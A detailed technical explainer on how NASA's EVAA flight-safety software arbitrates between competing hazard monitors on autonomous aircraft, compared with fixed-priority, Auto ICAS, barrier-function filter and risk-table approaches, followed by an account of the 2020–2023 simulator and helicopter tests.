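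A maneuver can also avoid one hazard but create a worse one. Suppose a drone is about to hit another empty drone, which the weightings above rate at 10, and the air-collision monitor requests a dive toward a busy road. EVAA's first comparison would include no number for the harm the dive might do, because a monitor for people on the ground would not request control until the dive had begun. That monitor would then outrank the air-collision monitor, since EVAA compares the parties again as the situation changes, but by then the drone might be too low to recover.

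Even when every maneuver works, the rule limits the worst single harm, not the total. Suppose a left turn would remove one hazard rated at 100, while a climb would remove two others rated at 60 each. The Moral Compass chooses the left turn, which leaves hazards totaling 120, although the climb would have left only 100. Two monitors that request the same maneuver carry no more weight than the one with the higher rating, because the rule takes the maximum of their consequences instead of adding them.

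These exceptions follow from the logic of the rule, which does not show how often EVAA would meet them. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* reports that EVAA resolved priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards, including highly complex ones, in ways that could exceed human abilities. Judging the rule from those results would require knowing which conflicts the team tried and the best available maneuver in each.

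### A maneuver that satisfies both monitors

The most avoidable failure occurs when both monitors' requirements could have been satisfied. In the ridge example, suppose the drone could also climb and must stay at least 100 meters from the airplane and 20 meters from the ground. These distances are also invented.

| Maneuver | Closest distance to the airplane | Closest distance to the ridge |
|---|---|---|
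| Left turn | 300 m | Collision |
| Right turn | Collision | 200 m |
| Climb | 120 m | 30 m |

A monitor that checks only for traffic will rank the left turn first because it leaves the most room, and one that checks only for terrain will rank the right turn first for the same reason. Both will rank the climb second, although it is the only maneuver that avoids both collisions. If each monitor submits only its top-ranked maneuver, the Moral Compass has to choose between a left turn into terrain and a right turn into traffic.

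The airplane that Shield AI flew between traffic and terrain in 2025 escaped with a left turn and a climb, but Logan does not explain how the software selected that maneuver. Hobbs and colleagues give a milder example of what separate monitors can miss, in which an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. EVAA might avoid the ground first and leave the permitted airspace, though another maneuver could have avoided both. They note that whether this is acceptable depends on the scenario.

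The label "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence" in Skoog's 2018 diagram may refer to a remedy. If monitors could rule out one another's maneuvers, EVAA could discard those before sending the winning monitor's maneuver to the autopilot. This is an interpretation of the label, because NASA has not published a description of this step.

In the ridge example, the terrain monitor would mark the left turn as non-viable, and the air-collision monitor would mark the right turn as non-viable. The air-collision monitor would still have control, but maneuver selection would discard the left turn and use the climb.

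The words "by Consequence" would matter when the monitors had ruled out every maneuver. Suppose the well-clear monitor, which has a consequence of 2, also marked the climb as non-viable because the drone would still pass too close to the airplane for normal flight. EVAA could then apply the objections in order of consequence and ignore any that would remove the last remaining maneuver. It would rule out the right turn, then the left turn, and ignore the objection to the climb. The drone would climb, breaking a distance rule but avoiding both crashes.

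For this to work, a monitor would have to send its objections before it requests control. If the terrain monitor waited until only one escape path remained, and that path led toward the airplane, no compromise would be possible. With earlier warnings, the air-collision monitor could choose the climb while it was still available.

The remedy would also make EVAA harder to verify. Every monitor would have to evaluate maneuvers it had not requested, and engineers would have to test the selection step as well as the comparison of consequences. This may be why the label is missing from the 2020 diagram, though the designers could also have simplified the drawing. Without the selection step, the proof that the rule limits the worst unmet hazard still holds under its assumptions, but EVAA would sometimes leave a hazard unmet needlessly.

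### Ties and rapid switching

NASA has not published a rule for ties between monitors. Ties would be common if EVAA used only broad categories such as loss of life and loss of property, but rare if it used detailed numbers. A deterministic system still needs an explicit rule, because software that takes the first maximum in a list implicitly ranks tied monitors by their order in the list. Engineers could give priority to the monitor already in control, which would avoid an unnecessary change of direction, or to the one whose hazard leaves the least time to respond.

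Near-ties may cause more trouble than exact ties. In the example with three people aboard, suppose the estimated chance of hitting the airplane varies between 58% and 62%. The air-collision monitor's consequence then varies between about 296 and 316, while the terrain monitor's stays at 305. Control could pass back and forth between the two monitors several times a second, and their alternating left and right commands would keep the drone flying straight ahead.

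Hobbs and colleagues call this behavior chatter and mention hysteresis as one way to reduce it. With hysteresis, a monitor takes control only if its consequence is higher than that of the monitor in control by at least a set margin. If the terrain monitor has control and the margin is 10%, the air-collision monitor's consequence must reach 335.5, so a fluctuation to 316 would not change which monitor has control. If the airplane turns toward the drone and the chance of a collision jumps to 90%, the air-collision monitor's consequence rises to 459, and it takes over. A wider margin would suppress more chatter but delay some justified changes of control.

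The published descriptions of the Moral Compass don't mention such a margin. The terrain monitor's latch stops that monitor from changing its own request, but it doesn't stop the arbiter from giving control to another monitor. The integrity manager's persistence checks might help by filtering out brief errors if they also require a request to last for a moment before it counts, but the label in Skoog's diagram doesn't establish that they do.

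A change of rules could also cause a switch. If a drone crosses the Tulsa city limit halfway through an escape, the new weightings might reverse the monitors' ranking even though the danger is the same. Freezing the rules until the escape ends would prevent this, but NASA has not said whether EVAA does so.

### Hazards with different deadlines

The maximum contains no term for time, so the Moral Compass may respond to a hazard that could wait before one that is urgent. Suppose that an empty drone must immediately begin a four-second maneuver to avoid a ridge. The air-collision monitor has also requested control, but its escape would work if it began within six seconds. It made the request early because the pilot of the other airplane may turn unexpectedly. The drone could therefore avoid the ridge first and have two seconds to spare. Instead, the Moral Compass compares 210 for the air collision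 with 5 for the ridge and gives control to the air-collision monitor, and the drone hits the ridge.

Waiting is risky, however, because the six-second figure is a forecast. If the delay raises the chance of hitting the airplane by more than about 2.4 percentage points, the expected harm exceeds the value of the drone, and the rule's apparent mistake could be the right choice. An arbiter that considered deadlines would also need an estimate of how reliable they are.

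EVAA calculates the time left to evade, but Hook and Skoog place this calculation inside the ground-collision monitor and do not show it among the data sent to the arbiter. The design limits this problem indirectly. Collision monitors wait until little time remains before requesting control, so two that request it together should have similar deadlines. Monitors with wider margins may not fit this pattern. The rules of behavior could also raise a consequence as time runs out, but NASA has not published any rules that do so.

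### A monitor that reports too high a consequence

The Moral Compass works only if the monitors' numbers are comparable. A software error that raised the terrain monitor's consequence from 5 to 500 would make the empty drone turn toward the crewed airplane, even though the arbiter had followed its rule correctly. An error that made a consequence too low would be just as dangerous, because the arbiter could prioritize a trivial hazard over a fatal collision that another monitor had correctly detected.

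EVAA's first defense against inconsistent hazard ratings is to have all the monitors take their weightings from the same rules of behavior. This should prevent one development team from rating hazards out of 10 while another rates them out of 1,000. It would not correct a monitor that forecasts the wrong harm or applies the weightings incorrectly.

The integrity manager, the only published safeguard against these faults, may catch some of them. Its mission progress checks could detect a monitor that repeatedly took control without cause, because the drone would probably not reach its destination. But a false consequence can cause damage in a few seconds, and no label in Skoog's 2018 diagram refers to checking the consequence itself.

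A simple range check would help. With nobody aboard or below, a valid number from the terrain monitor should not exceed the value of the drone, so EVAA could reject anything higher.

The mission software should not be free to choose its own consequence rating, because EVAA's design assumes that this software may be faulty. A faulty route planner that assigned itself a consequence of 10,000 would outrank every monitor in the example. A trusted component could calculate the rating or limit it to a value below that of any threat to life. The 2020 diagram shows a consequence arriving with the mission's guidance but doesn't identify which component calculates it.

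### If the arbiter itself fails

Every safety monitor depends on the Moral Compass, EVAA's arbiter, and its switch to reach the controls. If the arbiter stops, the terrain and air-collision monitors cannot control the aircraft, even if they still work. The reasoning in the 2016 certification proposal implies that the arbiter would need to meet the strictest standard that applies to any hazard it handles.

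The rule only has to find the largest number in a short list. That takes a few lines of code, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a program that plans maneuvers. Most of the difficulty lies instead in the consequences and the rules behind them. Even verified code can stop if the processor fails or another program blocks it.

NASA has not published an account of what EVAA does when the Moral Compass fails. Its diagrams include health checks for the software but do not show a backup arbiter or which position the switch takes if it receives no instruction. Leaving the mission software in control would keep the drone flying without protection. Handing control to a contingency function, such as a forced landing, would require a route to the autopilot that did not depend on the Moral Compass.

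The nearest published answer concerns SAFE, a version of EVAA from the defense contractor MTSI, whose staff worked with NASA's team during development. MTSI's *Supervised Autonomous Function Executive*, a 2022 briefing, describes software divided into separate processes, so that if one component crashes, the others keep working. Components send regular signals called heartbeats to show they are running. Hardware watchdogs, timers that typically reset a computer when the signals stop, help the system recover.

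This protects well against the loss of one monitor. If a weather monitor crashes, the terrain monitor can still request control. If the arbiter crashes, the other components may keep working, but their requests will not reach the aircraft until the arbiter restarts. A drone flying at 45 knots would travel about 46 meters during a two-second restart, and collision monitors act with little time to spare. A watchdog also cannot detect an arbiter that keeps sending heartbeats while choosing the wrong monitor. Detecting that error would take a second, independent comparison of the consequences, which MTSI's briefing does not describe.

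## Other ways to settle the same conflict

EVAA settles a conflict by giving one monitor control of the aircraft, so it can miss a maneuver that would satisfy both monitors. In the earlier example, a drone has a ridge on its left and an airplane on its right, and only a climb avoids both. Engineers have flown four other kinds of system that handle competing safety demands differently.

### Terrain before traffic

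Airline cockpits rank conflicting alerts in a fixed order. For example, a terrain warning may call for a climb while TCAS, the system for avoiding other aircraft, calls for a descent. The FAA's technical standard order for terrain warning equipment, TSO-C151, ranks warnings to pull up above those from TCAS. While a pull-up warning is active, TCAS stops giving escape instructions, so the pilots hear only one command, which they carry out themselves.

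A ranked list is very easy to verify because engineers can read off the result for every pair of alerts, and the result never depends on an estimate made in flight. But the order of the list rests on an assumption about who is in danger. If two airliners carry 150 people each, one hitting the ground would kill 150 people, and a collision between them would kill 300. Avoiding the ground first is then better if the chance of an air collision is below 50%. The chance is usually lower than that because many aircraft that set off TCAS would have missed anyway, and the other crew can also turn away.

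The same order would be wrong for an empty drone. Skoog's 2018 briefing ranks avoiding air collisions first. In the ridge example, the airline order would turn the drone right, toward the people in the airplane, and Skoog's would turn it left, into the ridge. Neither order includes a check for a climb that would avoid both. An airliner might climb anyway, but only because that is its standard escape from terrain.

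### Traffic escapes that already avoid the ground

Midair collisions cause about 24% of F-16 losses, second only to collisions with the ground. The Air Force responded with the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), which combines Auto GCAS with Auto ACAS, a similar system for avoiding other aircraft.

*Integrated Collision Avoidance System Undergoing Phased USAF Testing* (Norris, 2016) describes Auto ICAS as two programs on separate hardware. The traffic program runs mainly in a training pod on the wingtip, and the ground program runs inside the aircraft. They communicate over the F-16's standard data bus.

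The traffic program continually forecasts escape paths 4.5 seconds ahead. It shares data with other aircraft that carry the pod, and the aircraft coordinate which way each will go. Ed Griffin, Lockheed Martin's program manager, told Norris that the design gives priority to the ground program and makes the traffic program "terrain aware". The traffic program should never command an escape that the ground program would then have to correct.

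In the ridge example, this design would reject the left turn because of the terrain and the right turn because of the airplane, leaving only the climb. If the ridge were too high to climb over, the traffic program would have no acceptable escape. The stated priority implies that the drone would then stay clear of the ridge and risk hitting the airplane.

The terrain check resembles the one in the iGCAS patent and also works in only one direction. Griffin's description includes no check of ground escapes against traffic, so a pull-up from a hillside could lead toward an aircraft above.

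The Air Force Test Pilot School first tried the combined system in 2015, against virtual targets and another F-16. A larger program began in May 2016 and had completed 17 of about 110 planned flights by early August. In *Inside View*, Norris describes flying in one of two F-16s on a later test that included the conflict between terrain and traffic. The two fighters flew head-on through a gap between two peaks. They were 1,200 feet apart in altitude for safety, but the software treated them as level. Both rolled right and pulled into a 5 g climbing turn, which took Norris's aircraft between the other fighter and the mountain. Test pilot Jameel Janjua told Aviation Week that the team was trying to force a choice between the airplane and the ground, and that "the smart decision is that it will avoid both".

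When one fighter overtook the other in the same gap, the system commanded a climb instead. It also handled a supersonic head-on pass, in which the aircraft closed at about 2,400 feet per second, so a 4.5-second forecast covered only about two miles. With the altitude offset removed, the fighters would have missed each other by 352 feet.

In one crossing at 20,000 feet, the system activated but neither aircraft maneuvered, because both had violated "exclusion zones". Norris does not define these zones, but they were presumably a safety limit for the tests. During a mock gunfight, Norris's aircraft came within 375 feet of the other, and the system correctly gave no warning tone.

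These flight results come closest to showing that a maneuver can satisfy both demands, but the Air Force Research Laboratory reported that the system could not enter service without a better data link, because the one used in the tests was unsuitable for operational aircraft. The laboratory was also developing an F-35 version with the United Kingdom, with flight tests due in summer 2022, and expected it to have the same problem.

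### Changing the command as little as possible

A third method does not choose between monitors at all. A filter takes the command from the untrusted controller and finds the nearest command that satisfies every safety limit. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, write the problem as

minimize ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every limit i,

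where u_des is the command the controller requested, u is the command sent to the aircraft, and x is the aircraft's state. Each BCᵢ is a barrier constraint,

BCᵢ = dhᵢ/dt + α(hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the remaining safety margin for one hazard and dhᵢ/dt is how fast it is changing. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows with the margin. A large margin may therefore shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. The hᵢ in such a filter are called control barrier functions.

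Suppose the drone can control only its sideways speed u, with positive values to the right. It has a margin of 40 meters to the ridge on its left and 60 meters to the airplane on its right. The airplane is drifting toward it at 5 meters per second, and α(h) is 0.2h. All these figures are invented. The two constraints are

u ≥ −0.2 × 40 = −8 (for the ridge)

u ≤ 0.2 × 60 − 5 = 7 (for the airplane).

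If the route planner requests 3 meters per second to the right, the filter leaves the command alone. If it requests 12 meters per second to the left, the filter reduces the speed to 8. Both hazards limit the same command, so the system doesn't have to choose one monitor over the other. A filter that also controlled the drone's climb could find the maneuver over the ridge, provided its margins allowed for how slowly the drone climbs.

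### When no command satisfies every limit

Now suppose the airplane drifts toward the drone at 25 meters per second. The airplane's constraint becomes u ≤ −13, while the ridge's constraint is still u ≥ −8. No sideways speed satisfies both, so the optimization problem has no solution.

A more permissive filter would only postpone this. With α(h) = 0.5h, any speed between −20 and 5 is acceptable at first. But the two margins total 100 meters, and that total shrinks by 25 meters per second however the drone moves sideways. After two seconds the filter has no acceptable commands left, and after four seconds the total margin is zero.

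Each limit is reasonable by itself, and the failure comes from combining them. In their 2021 tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest set of states from which some command can keep the system safe forever. If designers have an accurate model and can keep the aircraft inside that set, the problem always has a solution. This is feasible for a fixed altitude floor and a fixed geofence, but much harder for traffic, because another pilot may turn at any moment.

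The designer still has to decide what the software does when there is no solution. In *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*, Llanes and Coogan's filter returns a prepared backup command that slows a quadrotor and brings it back to where it was. They tested the filter on a 700-gram quadrotor flying a circle half a meter in radius with one obstacle in the way. A drone in winged flight cannot stop in the air as a small quadrotor can, so its backup would have to be a turn or a climb, which might also be blocked.

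Another common remedy lets the filter break limits. The designer adds a penalty for each violation to the quantity being minimized, and the software chooses the combination of violations with the lowest total penalty. This guarantees an answer, but someone has to set one penalty for hitting an airplane and another for hitting a ridge, which raises the same questions as EVAA's rules of behavior.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues relied on a human pilot to resolve the conflict. They analyzed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter would keep the wingman away from the lead and inside a geofence. The proposed objectives were to test each protection separately and then both together. A minimum altitude throughout the test would protect against hitting terrain.

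If the filter could not find a safe command, it was to alert the safety pilot. If an error stopped it from correcting the network, it was also to signal a selector to switch control to the pilot automatically. The analysis added a check before the filter was switched on, because a wingman that started too close to the geofence or the lead might already have no safe command.

The wingman would also have had a separate envelope monitor, which watched quantities such as speed and angle of attack and gave control to the pilot if they went out of range. A hard turn away from the lead could satisfy the filter but trip the envelope monitor. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues required the filter to work within the envelope monitor's limits, which settles the conflict during design. They did not design the filter to avoid the turbulent wake behind the lead. An escape could take the wingman into that wake,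 and only the safety pilot would be watching for it.

### Filters on the X-62

The X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing new control software, was one of the two aircraft considered for Have Leash. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a similar filter in a detailed simulation of the X-62, again with a neural network as the untrusted controller. In one scenario, the network steered the simulated X-62 toward another aircraft, and the filter supplied the evasive commands.

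A filter called Guardrails then flew on the real aircraft between September 9 and 20, 2024. It adjusted the commands for roll rate and load factor, which is how hard the aircraft pulls. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), it passed all 14 test points, which combined several limits and included attempts by pilots to break them. The limits pilots tried to break included geofence, altitude and g limits, according to Aerospace America.

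The fourteen successes are good evidence that a filter can enforce several limits at once on a fast aircraft, even against a skilled opponent, but they are too few to show high reliability. Fixed limits are also easier to handle than terrain and traffic, because the team can check before takeoff that the limits allow a safe command.

Human pilots flew those tests. In July 2025, 3Laws Robotics and the Air Force Test Pilot School began extending Guardrails to AI pilots. In the first phase, they combined the filter with an AI pilot in simulations that included unsafe maneuvers, to prepare for later flights. *Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test Programs* (Bennet, 2026) describes two further programs that the X-62 has flown since. The programs were meant to show that the aircraft could follow AI commands without exceeding limits set by its users, and one focused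 on enhanced safety protocols.

### Choosing an emergency action by risk

NASA's Langley Research Center took an approach closer to EVAA's, in which the software estimates the harm a failure would cause. It tested this approach on an eight-rotor drone with an ordinary commercial autopilot. A separate computer watched for hazards and could order the autopilot to land at once, fly to an assigned landing site, or hover.

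The software first estimates the chance that the drone will lose control, from the state of its motors, battery and autopilot and from the wind. It then predicts where the drone would fall and how likely it would be to hurt somebody there, allowing for the number of people and whether buildings shelter them. Ancel, Young and colleagues, in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, combine the two estimates in a table:

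| Chance of losing control | Chance of a casualty if it falls: below 25% | 25% to 75% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Land at once | Land at once | Land at once |
| 10% to 50% | Continue | Go to landing site | Land at once |
| 1% to 10% | Continue | Go to landing site | Go to landing site |
| Below 1% | Continue | Continue | Continue or ask the operator |

The table is simple to check, but it does not always rank the greater risk as more urgent. A drone with a 49% chance of losing control and a 24% chance of then hurting somebody has a combined risk of about 12%, and the table lets it continue. If the figures are 1% and 25%, the combined risk is 0.25%, but the drone must go to a landing site. Multiplying the estimates would avoid this, but it would give more weight to small differences between probabilities that rest partly on expert judgment.

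Other hazards have fixed responses. The system recommends landing at once if it loses satellite navigation, and hovering if the aircraft flies within 50 feet of an obstacle. When two recommendations conflict, the system follows a priority order that the operator set before the flight: landing at once, then the landing site, then hovering. Langley's system therefore uses risk to produce one of the recommendations and a fixed priority to choose among them.

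NASA flew the system 61 times while logging its commands without sending them to the autopilot, then 54 times between July 2022 and October 2023 with the commands connected. The buildings and crowds in these flights were virtual. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues) describes a clash in one of the later flights. The drone was in a narrow corridor between two buildings, which called for a hover, and above a dense crowd, which called for an immediate landing. The system followed its order of priority and began to descend, and the pilot took over within seconds.

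The software worked as intended, but the case shows a weakness in the order. The crowd made landing more urgent, even though landing there would bring the drone down among the same people. A controlled descent is better than a fall, and it gives people time to move. But the system compared the urgency of the two actions without estimating the harm each would do, and EVAA's published rule also leaves out that estimate.

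Langley's software checks that the autopilot can perform an action before sending it, a useful safeguard that NASA has not described for EVAA. For example, it orders a flight to the landing site only if navigation is healthy and the landing coordinates are valid. The check never had to block a command in flight, so the evidence that it works comes from laboratory tests. The component that sends the command also computes its own recommendation from the raw data and overrides the risk software if the two disagree.

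On a second flight, the priority order could not settle a conflict because one of the demands did not pass through the arbiter. As the drone approached a virtual building, its telemetry signal briefly weakened, and the autopilot's own emergency function started flying it to a landing site before the expected obstacle alert.

Langley's drone had no traffic monitor in these flights. Simulation and flight tests in 2024 included coordinating the system with a traffic monitor. In the ridge example, the drone's obstacle response would stop it short of the ridge but leave it hovering in the airplane's path.

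### What each method makes easier

| Method | Verification | Adding a monitor | Finding a maneuver that avoids both hazards | When there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Easiest, because the rule is a short list | Insert it in the list | Only by luck | Avoids the higher-ranked hazard |
| Auto ICAS | Traffic escapes need checking against terrain | Check existing escapes against the new hazard | Yes, among the paths it forecasts | Ground has priority |
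| Constraint filter | Designers must show that the limits are compatible | Add a limit and repeat that analysis | Yes, if its controls and margins allow one | Backup command, human pilot or penalties |
| Langley's risk table | Tables are easy to test, but the estimates are harder | Assign it an action | Not attempted | Takes the highest-ranked action |
| EVAA | The rule is short, but the consequences are harder | Rate its hazard on the common scale | Possibly, if monitors can rule out one another's maneuvers | Avoids the hazard with the highest consequence |

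Adding a hazard to the filter takes only one more constraint in the optimization problem, but that constraint can remove the last safe command in situations that worked before, so developers have to analyze the whole set of limits again. A fixed list avoids this analysis because it doesn't guarantee protection against the lower-ranked hazard. Langley's tests suggest that even simple logic needs thorough checking. The team ran 92 configurations of the risk model on the bench and found a design error on the first pass.

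Auto ICAS gets much of the benefit of joint planning without rewriting the ground system. Norris reports that it left the functions of the F-16's existing Auto GCAS unchanged, so engineers should be able to reuse much of the evidence for that system. The approach would be harder to extend to five hazards, because each monitor's escapes might need checking against the other four, which means 20 checks instead of one.

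The flight programs used different aircraft and different hazards, so we can't tell from their results which method is safest. Together they show that searching for a compromise and ranking the hazards are separate tasks, and one system can do both. It could first search for a maneuver that satisfies every monitor, then use a ranking only if the search fails. Auto ICAS is the closest flown example, and its ranking always puts avoiding the ground first. Ranking by EVAA's consequences instead could account for who is aboard each aircraft.

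## Simulators and helicopters in place of the planned drone flights, 2020 to 2025

NASA planned to fly EVAA next on the HQ-90, a drone made by L3Harris, with several monitors that could request control. NASA says the pandemic kept the team from completing its flight tests, so the team tested the software mainly in simulators. NASA later flew a version of EVAA on two helicopters, but this version ran only one algorithm at a time, so the monitors never competed for control.

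### What the team had planned to fly

This work was part of the Resilient Autonomy project, which NASA ran with the FAA and the Defense Department. NASA wanted the results to inform airworthiness requirements for future autonomous aircraft, including unpiloted ones with no radio link. NASA's *Research, Technology, and Engineering Report* (2021) also lists US Southern Command, US Special Operations Command and Amazon Prime Air among the partners.

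The HQ-90 can fly for 12 to 22 hours, depending on its payload, so it was a reasonable choice for the long rural delivery flights that the team later simulated.

When California issued its stay-at-home order in March 2020, the team was preparing to fly the second of its four software builds. Those flights would not have tested the Moral Compass, because a person triggers the maneuvers in that build and the third build was the first to include the collision monitors.

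The pandemic also stopped the 2020 flights of the terrain monitor on a Lancair light airplane, which had begun the year before.

### The drone flights that did take place

Both HQ-90s flew before the project ended in 2021. NASA refers on one page to functional flights of the two "baseline" drones and to basic functional flights of an "EVAA-modified" HQ-90, but also says there that the pandemic prevented the team from flight-testing the system. The flights probably checked that the drones and their added equipment worked, without giving EVAA a hazard to avoid.

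In March 2021, the team flew a different drone, an Alta 8, over Rosamond North Lakebed in California. These flights collected data with the Nav Module, a navigation system developed by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and did not test arbitration. The Nav Module was probably one of the two vision navigation systems that NASA intended for EVAA and had tested only to a limited extent. Such a system could help a drone's terrain monitor keep working after the drone loses satellite navigation.

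The Defense Department was planning to fund flight tests of the HQ-90 with EVAA in 2022. Neither the department nor NASA appears to have published results from those flights, or from any later flight of EVAA on a small drone. The slide in Skoog's 2018 briefing that shows a tower and a no-fly zone is therefore still the only public evidence that EVAA resolved a conflict between monitors on a drone in flight.

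### Testing from home

The team connected EVAA's flight hardware to X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. X-Plane generated the signals that would normally come from the aircraft's sensors, and EVAA sent its commands to a simulated autopilot. Ethan Williams, the project's software lead, demonstrated the system to the Defense Department and the FAA over Microsoft Teams. He flew the simulated aircraft from home with a joystick, and EVAA took over when it detected a hazard. Skoog noted that the person at the controls also had to do the work normally done by support staff on the ground.

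Like the earlier hardware-in-the-loop simulations, this tests the code and the processor well but is less useful for checking the monitors' forecasts. The second build's maneuvers were meant to show how the real drone responded, but in a simulator they show only how the simulated drone responds. If engineers fit a forecast to a simulated drone and test it on the same one, it can look accurate even if the real drone turns more slowly. NASA acknowledged the limitations of simulation data in its certification work with the FAA.

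By the end of the project, the software had several functions that NASA had planned for the fourth build, including the well-clear monitor, in-flight route replanning and forced landing. The team tested it against extreme terrain, obstacles and weather. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Ends, Autonomy Research Ongoing* includes an image from a simulation in which the terrain monitor takes over from the pilot of a small drone.

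### Simulation results without numbers

NASA reports that the system avoided midair collisions at a rate "greatly exceeding" the standards then under consideration for small drones, but gives neither the rate nor the standards.

One common measure is the number of near misses with the system divided by the number without it. In a hypothetical test, if 1,000 simulated encounters produced 200 near misses when the drone took no action and 20 when the traffic monitor was working, the ratio would be 0.1. The choice of encounters matters because the ratio could improve with no change to the software if the test included more intruders that were easy to avoid.

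Even an excellent ratio would not show that the Moral Compass works, because the traffic monitor can succeed without competing with any other monitor when the only hazard is another aircraft. A test of the Moral Compass would put terrain or a no-fly zone in the way of the escape maneuver. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* reports success in such conflicts, but its published summary does not give the number of conflicts.

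The team's field inspections were a useful check on the forced-landing results because a person visiting a proposed landing site can see recent changes, such as a new fence, that would be missing from the simulator's stored map.

iGCAS now corrected for air sinking behind ridges. According to NASA, evaluators rated it as clearly exceeding human capability in simulations of the HQ-90 and a Cessna 172. NASA doesn't say how many evaluators there were or how they made the comparison.

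### Where the software went next

Warwick reports in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* that NASA delivered EVAA to several other agencies for possible use on military and civil aircraft. When the project ended, Defense Department offices were beginning to adapt EVAA to various aircraft. The FAA was funding flights on a light airplane and planned to keep using EVAA as an example of a highly autonomous aircraft while expanding its certification guidance.

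NASA itself next used the software in research on air taxis, where the team called it "middleware". *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) describes flight tests with the helicopter maker Sikorsky and DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. Sikorsky provided two helicopters that software could fly, a modified S-76 and a modified Black Hawk. They stood in for the electric air taxis that NASA expects to see over cities.

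The main purpose was to test two programs for avoiding other aircraft:

- **ACAS-Xr** handles aircraft that are already fairly close. It belongs to a family of systems intended to replace the TCAS used in airliners, and can begin alerting the pilot about 90 seconds before the closest approach.
- **The Autonomous Operations Planner** looks for conflicts up to three minutes ahead and offers the pilot new routes.

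The middleware also hosted iGCAS and a program for steep automatic approaches. All four were in one software build, so the team could switch between them without landing to reload the computer.

The flights took place in Connecticut and over Long Island Sound:

| Date | Helicopters | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | S-76 | Follow planned routes in wind |
| November 2022 | S-76 | Check fixes to the data connections |
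| February 2023 | Black Hawk | See whether it could follow the same commands |
| June 2023 | Both | Fly the first encounters between the two |
| October 2023 | Both | Fly the full set of encounters, plus ground avoidance and approaches |

The two helicopters flew 71.7 hours in 23 missions. The S-76 has conventional mechanical controls with hydraulic assistance, while the Black Hawk's controls are electronic. The middleware could command both, which supports NASA's claim that couplers make EVAA easier to move between aircraft, although Sikorsky's own software had already hidden many of the differences.

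### A coupler that rocked the helicopters

The traffic programs specified where a helicopter should be at a given time, but Sikorsky's software required a speed. The coupler therefore had to convert times into speeds.

In the 2023 flights, it selected the point that the helicopter should reach in three seconds and divided the distance to that point by three seconds to get a speed. Suppose the plan calls for 100 knots and the helicopter is running one second late. The point is then four seconds away at the planned speed, so the helicopter would have to fly at about 133 knots to reach it on time. Into a 20-knot headwind, it would need an airspeed of about 153 knots, above the S-76's 140-knot cruising speed. A controller adjusted the result before the middleware sent it, but the commands still sometimes reached the helicopters' speed limits.

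Helicopters change speed by tilting, so repeated corrections made them rock. In the first flights, they rocked about 5 or 6 degrees in each direction every five seconds. Engineers reduced the rocking by adding and tuning the controller but did not eliminate it. The crews rarely found it objectionable, and the team could still collect its data.

The same problem could affect a safety monitor, whose forecast has to include any delays and oscillations that the coupler introduces.

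### Setting up a near miss

The team flew the two helicopters toward each other to give the traffic program a realistic conflict to respond to. The S-76 carried the program being tested, and the Black Hawk acted as the intruder. Each helicopter circled at an assigned location until the middleware calculated that both could reach their starting points on time. The middleware then flew them along planned routes until the program detected the conflict.

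Most of the routes passed within 0.1 or 0.2 nautical miles of each other. Two helicopters crossing at right angles at 100 knots approach each other at about 240 feet per second, so a timing error of 2.5 seconds would change their separation by about 0.1 nautical miles. Baccheschi and colleagues considered it impractical to fly such encounters by hand, except at very low speeds. The middleware was therefore valuable for running the tests, apart from any role as a safety system.

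The June 2023 flights completed only two encounters. Position reports from the Black Hawk sometimes arrived late or dropped out for 10 to 45 seconds. At 240 feet per second, a 10-second delay equals 2,400 feet, about twice the larger of the planned miss distances. The main cause was an error in the software the team used to read the reports, which they later corrected.

The displays also sometimes showed the system as healthy when it wasn't, because the software did not check its network connections properly. EVAA's integrity manager is supposed to catch such faults, but the helicopter version probably lacked some of the consistency checks in the HQ-90 design. Baccheschi and colleagues list comparisons between different kinds of sensors as future work.

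### Results from October 2023

The team completed all 33 planned test points for ACAS-Xr and 34 of the 51 for the planner. These figures don't measure how often the systems avoided collisions. Baccheschi and colleagues say the team did not have time to fly every encounter, and their flight log records three failed attempts with the planner.

The crews broke off two encounters under the test's safety rules. In one, somebody had set the Black Hawk's transponder incorrectly. In the other, ACAS-Xr had already begun an automatic escape, which apparently would have prevented a collision but might not have kept the helicopters as far apart as the rules required.

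*Flight Evaluation of In-Flight Strategic Path Planning Automation for Future High-Density Operations* (Barrows, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the planner's results. The team added up to 330 virtual aircraft to the airspace to represent traffic over a busy city. The planner met or exceeded all of its performance criteria in airspace with some restricted areas, but was less successful in narrow corridors, where it had fewer ways to change the route.

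The corridor tests in effect combined a traffic conflict with a geofence, because the team created each corridor by surrounding the S-76's route with virtual restricted airspace. But the planner handled both constraints itself, so EVAA did not have to choose between two monitors. Another group of tests changed the helicopter's required arrival time during a traffic conflict. The planner was supposed to avoid the traffic and meet the new time if it could, and otherwise let the helicopter arrive at a different time. This rule put safety before the mission, but the ranking was again made within one program.

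### One algorithm at a time

Baccheschi and colleagues describe the middleware as a multi-monitor run-time assurance system, but state that "only one algorithm was active at a time as a buildup to future research". An engineer on the ground selected the type of test on a display and sent the settings to the helicopters, making in advance the choice that the Moral Compass is meant to make in flight.

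The installed programs could have produced useful conflicts. For example, if an aircraft approached from above while the S-76 was flying low over the water, ACAS-Xr might call for a descent and iGCAS for a climb. ACAS-Xr has a setting for flight near airports that prevents this conflict by blocking instructions to descend. Like the rule for airliners, this is a fixed rule, and it does not compare consequences.

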